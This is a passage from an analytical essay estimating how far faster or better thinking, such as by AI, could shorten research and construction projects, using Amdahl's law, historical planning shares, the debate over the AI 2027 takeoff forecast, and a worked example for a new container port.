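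Economists disagree about how long such bottlenecks would last. In most of the growth models that *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews, steps that are hard to improve limit growth. In a model by Davidson and colleagues, growth can still explode if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an example of a bottleneck within AI research. If agents lack the "taste" to choose good research directions and the number of people stays the same, each additional agent adds less than the one before.

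### The dispute over AI 2027

AI 2027 is a scenario published in April 2025, in which AI systems take over AI research and soon become far more capable than people. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimate how quickly that could happen. They start from a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the coding in AI research as well as the best human coder, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. Their median estimates of how long people would take to get from there to superintelligence, without AI help and with a fixed supply of computers, add up to more than a century. They expect AI to shorten this to about a year by making research 5, then 25, then 250 and finally 2,000 times as fast.

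Amdahl's law makes such speed-ups look implausible. A 25-fold speed-up is possible only if work that doesn't get faster took up at most 4% of the original time. For a 2,000-fold speed-up, the limit is 0.05%, or a little over four hours in a year.

The forecast does allow for bottlenecks in its first step. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that coding becomes about 100 times as fast but research as a whole only five times as fast, because people still have to wait for experiments and discuss the results. They reach five by guessing at the gains from several changes to the rest of the work, such as concentrating computing power on the most urgent project (1.5 to 3 times as fast), running smaller experiments (1.2 to 2) and wasting less computing on faulty ones (1.2 to 2). If only coding sped up, it would have to take 81% of research time for research to become five times as fast.

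*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a post on LessWrong, argues that speed-ups this large need nearly every part of AI research to get faster, including collecting data and designing evaluations. The forecasters' answer to this kind of objection was that research could still become more than twice as fast even if running experiments took half of researchers' time and AI did not speed it up at all. This could happen if AI chose much better experiments, because researchers would learn more from each one. The post replies that research has many parts, and that better choices cannot make up for every slow one.

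Its critic later withdrew part of the objection in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, accepting that he had misread the milestones. A "superhuman AI researcher" has to be better than people at every task that would otherwise hold research up, so once it exists, no human task would slow research down. He still found the highest speed-ups hard to believe, partly because computing power and outside data would remain limited, and thought an AI that meets such a broad definition might take longer to build.

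A commenter then asked him to imagine an AI company with 300 mediocre researchers who think and write code 100 times more slowly. The commenter argued that it would surely make much less progress, so faster and better researchers should make much more. Under Amdahl's law, though, slowing thinking down changes a project's length more than speeding it up by the same factor. If thinking takes 10% of the time, making it 100 times slower makes the project take 10.9 times as long, while making it 100 times faster makes the project only 1.11 times as fast.

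The historical shares have little bearing on this dispute, because it concerns AI research, which doesn't involve construction work. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* separates bottlenecks to AI progress, such as computing power, from bottlenecks to automation, such as regulations and the time it takes to build factories. The shares for roads, weapons and drugs are evidence about bottlenecks to automation. Even if AI research became 25 times as fast, building factories and getting permits would still delay the use of the resulting AI.

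### Four objections to the base rate

Planners often keep planning because they are waiting for something else. The Chicago physicists refined their calculations while they waited nearly nine months for uranium and graphite, and faster thinking would not have shortened that wait. Such waits lower the estimate, which is why Overlord's share falls from 43% to 15% or less. However, the extra planning may have prevented mistakes, and planning would become the bottleneck if resources arrived sooner. By January 1944, for instance, Overlord's planning had fallen behind its supply of troops. These points limit how far the estimate should fall, but the broad share is still too high.

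Another objection is that execution also involves a great deal of thinking, so the estimate should be higher. The Manhattan Project's 10% counts only thinking before the first groundbreaking. If waiting for decisions and missing drawings also held up work for a tenth of the 29 months that followed, the narrow share would be 16 or 17% and the limit on the speedup would be 1.20. But idle crews do not always delay a project, and work-sampling studies suggest that crews wait for materials as well as for instructions. The correction is probably a few percentage points for most projects, though it could be larger where builders start with unfinished drawings.

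A faster thinker might also choose a plan with less physical work, for instance by comparing a hundred layouts for a port instead of three. Suppose the construction times of possible layouts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10% of the average. The best of three layouts would take about 8% less time than average, and the best of a hundred about 25% less, so comparing a hundred would make construction 1.22 times as fast as comparing three. Comparing a thousand would make it only 1.35 times as fast. These figures assume that the designer can predict construction times perfectly. If the prediction errors were as large as the real differences, comparing a hundred layouts instead of three would make construction only 1.14 times as fast.

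This objection could raise the estimate more than any of the others. But it depends on accurate predictions, which may require surveys and tests that have not happened yet. The people in charge also have to accept the better plan, as Brereton's refusal to add flights at Arnhem shows.

The last objection is that most of the cases are famous, large and successful, which could bias the estimate in either direction. Wartime projects had money and priority, so they spent less time waiting for institutions, which would make thinking a larger share of the remaining time. But large projects also involve more physical work than small ones, which would lower that share. Even the highway estimate covers only about 3% of federally funded projects, according to GAO's *Timely Highway Project Completion*.

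The historical cases also leave out failures. Most airborne operations planned in 1944 never took place, and most proposed American power plants never get built. All the time spent on those cancelled operations went into planning, and faster analysis might have ended some of them sooner. It might also save some projects that would otherwise fail, a benefit that does not show up in measures of duration. But ordinary highways and drugs have narrow shares of 14% and 19%, close to those of most of the famous cases. Fame alone therefore does not seem to explain the low shares, although all of them rest on rough judgements. The way the cases were selected is a reason to widen the range but keep its midpoint.

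### Faster thinking and better thinking

The base rate measures only what happens if the same plan arrives sooner. A better thinker would produce a different plan, which might need fewer tests, provoke fewer lawsuits or avoid a mistake. Better judgement might have prevented some of the Manhattan Project's delays, for example by leading Los Alamos to take Seaborg's warning more seriously, which faster drafting would not have done.

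Kokotajlo and Lifland give separate estimates for the two effects. They think that if every researcher at an AI company worked 30 times as fast, progress would be only seven times as fast, because the researchers would have much less computing power for each hour of thought. Making everyone as good as the company's best researcher would multiply the speed of progress by another 2.5. The first figure comes from informal polls about computing power, and the second from eight friends who work or used to work at AI companies, so both are little more than guesses.

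By the speed-up formula, a sevenfold gain from thinking 30 times as fast implies a thinking share of 89%, more than twice the highest narrow share in the table. AI research may be that unusual, since its experiments run on computers and researchers can redesign them to use less computing power. But an 89% share would make no sense for building a bridge or running a drug trial.

Future AI systems may also be better at thinking quickly than at having new ideas, or the reverse. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) leaves open whether current models can go beyond existing concepts or whether AI would be superhuman only in speed and memory. If it is superhuman only in those ways, the historical shares are a reasonable starting point, with some allowance for AI comparing more plans than people do. If AI also has better ideas, a forecaster has to estimate separately how much those ideas would shorten the parts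 of the project other than thinking.

### A worked estimate for a new port

Suppose a public company wants to build a container port on an undeveloped bay. With human planners, it expects the project to take twelve years, from the first funded study to the first commercial ship. Like a highway, the port needs permits, land and public consent, so highways are the nearest reference class, and their narrow share of 14% is the middle case.

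In the low case, the company's engineers finish most of their drawings while they wait for permits, so thinking delays the project by only nine months. In the high case, the seabed is complicated and builders often have to stop for new drawings, so the total delay from thinking is three years.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking that holds up the project | 9 months | 20 months | 36 months |
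| Institutional waiting | 60 months | 52 months | 40 months |
| Physical learning | 19 months | 18 months | 16 months |
| Physical work | 56 months | 54 months | 52 months |
| Total with human planners | 144 months | 144 months | 144 months |
| Narrow share | 6% | 14% | 25% |
| Total with instant thinking | 135 months | 124 months | 108 months |
| Speed-up limit | 1.07 | 1.16 | 1.33 |

The high case is higher than every narrow share in the earlier table except Market Garden's. In the middle case, a machine thinking ten times as fast as the engineers would already save 18 of the 20 months.

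Even the 20-month saving could shrink. Suppose 16 of those months come before construction and four during it, and that all the surveys and institutional waiting also come before construction. Instant thinking would then let dredging start in month 70 instead of month 86. If the only suitable dredger were busy elsewhere until month 80, the port would open after 134 months instead of 124, and the overall speed-up would be 1.07.

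Better thinking could save more than the 20 months. A different site might provoke fewer objections and cut institutional waiting by a quarter, or 13 months. A layout with a shorter breakwater might cut physical work by a sixth, or nine months, and better-placed borings might save six months of surveys. With the dredger available on time, the port would then open after 96 months, a speed-up of 1.5. These three estimates make up more than half of the total saving, but they are guesses and would need evidence from ports where someone had tried such changes.
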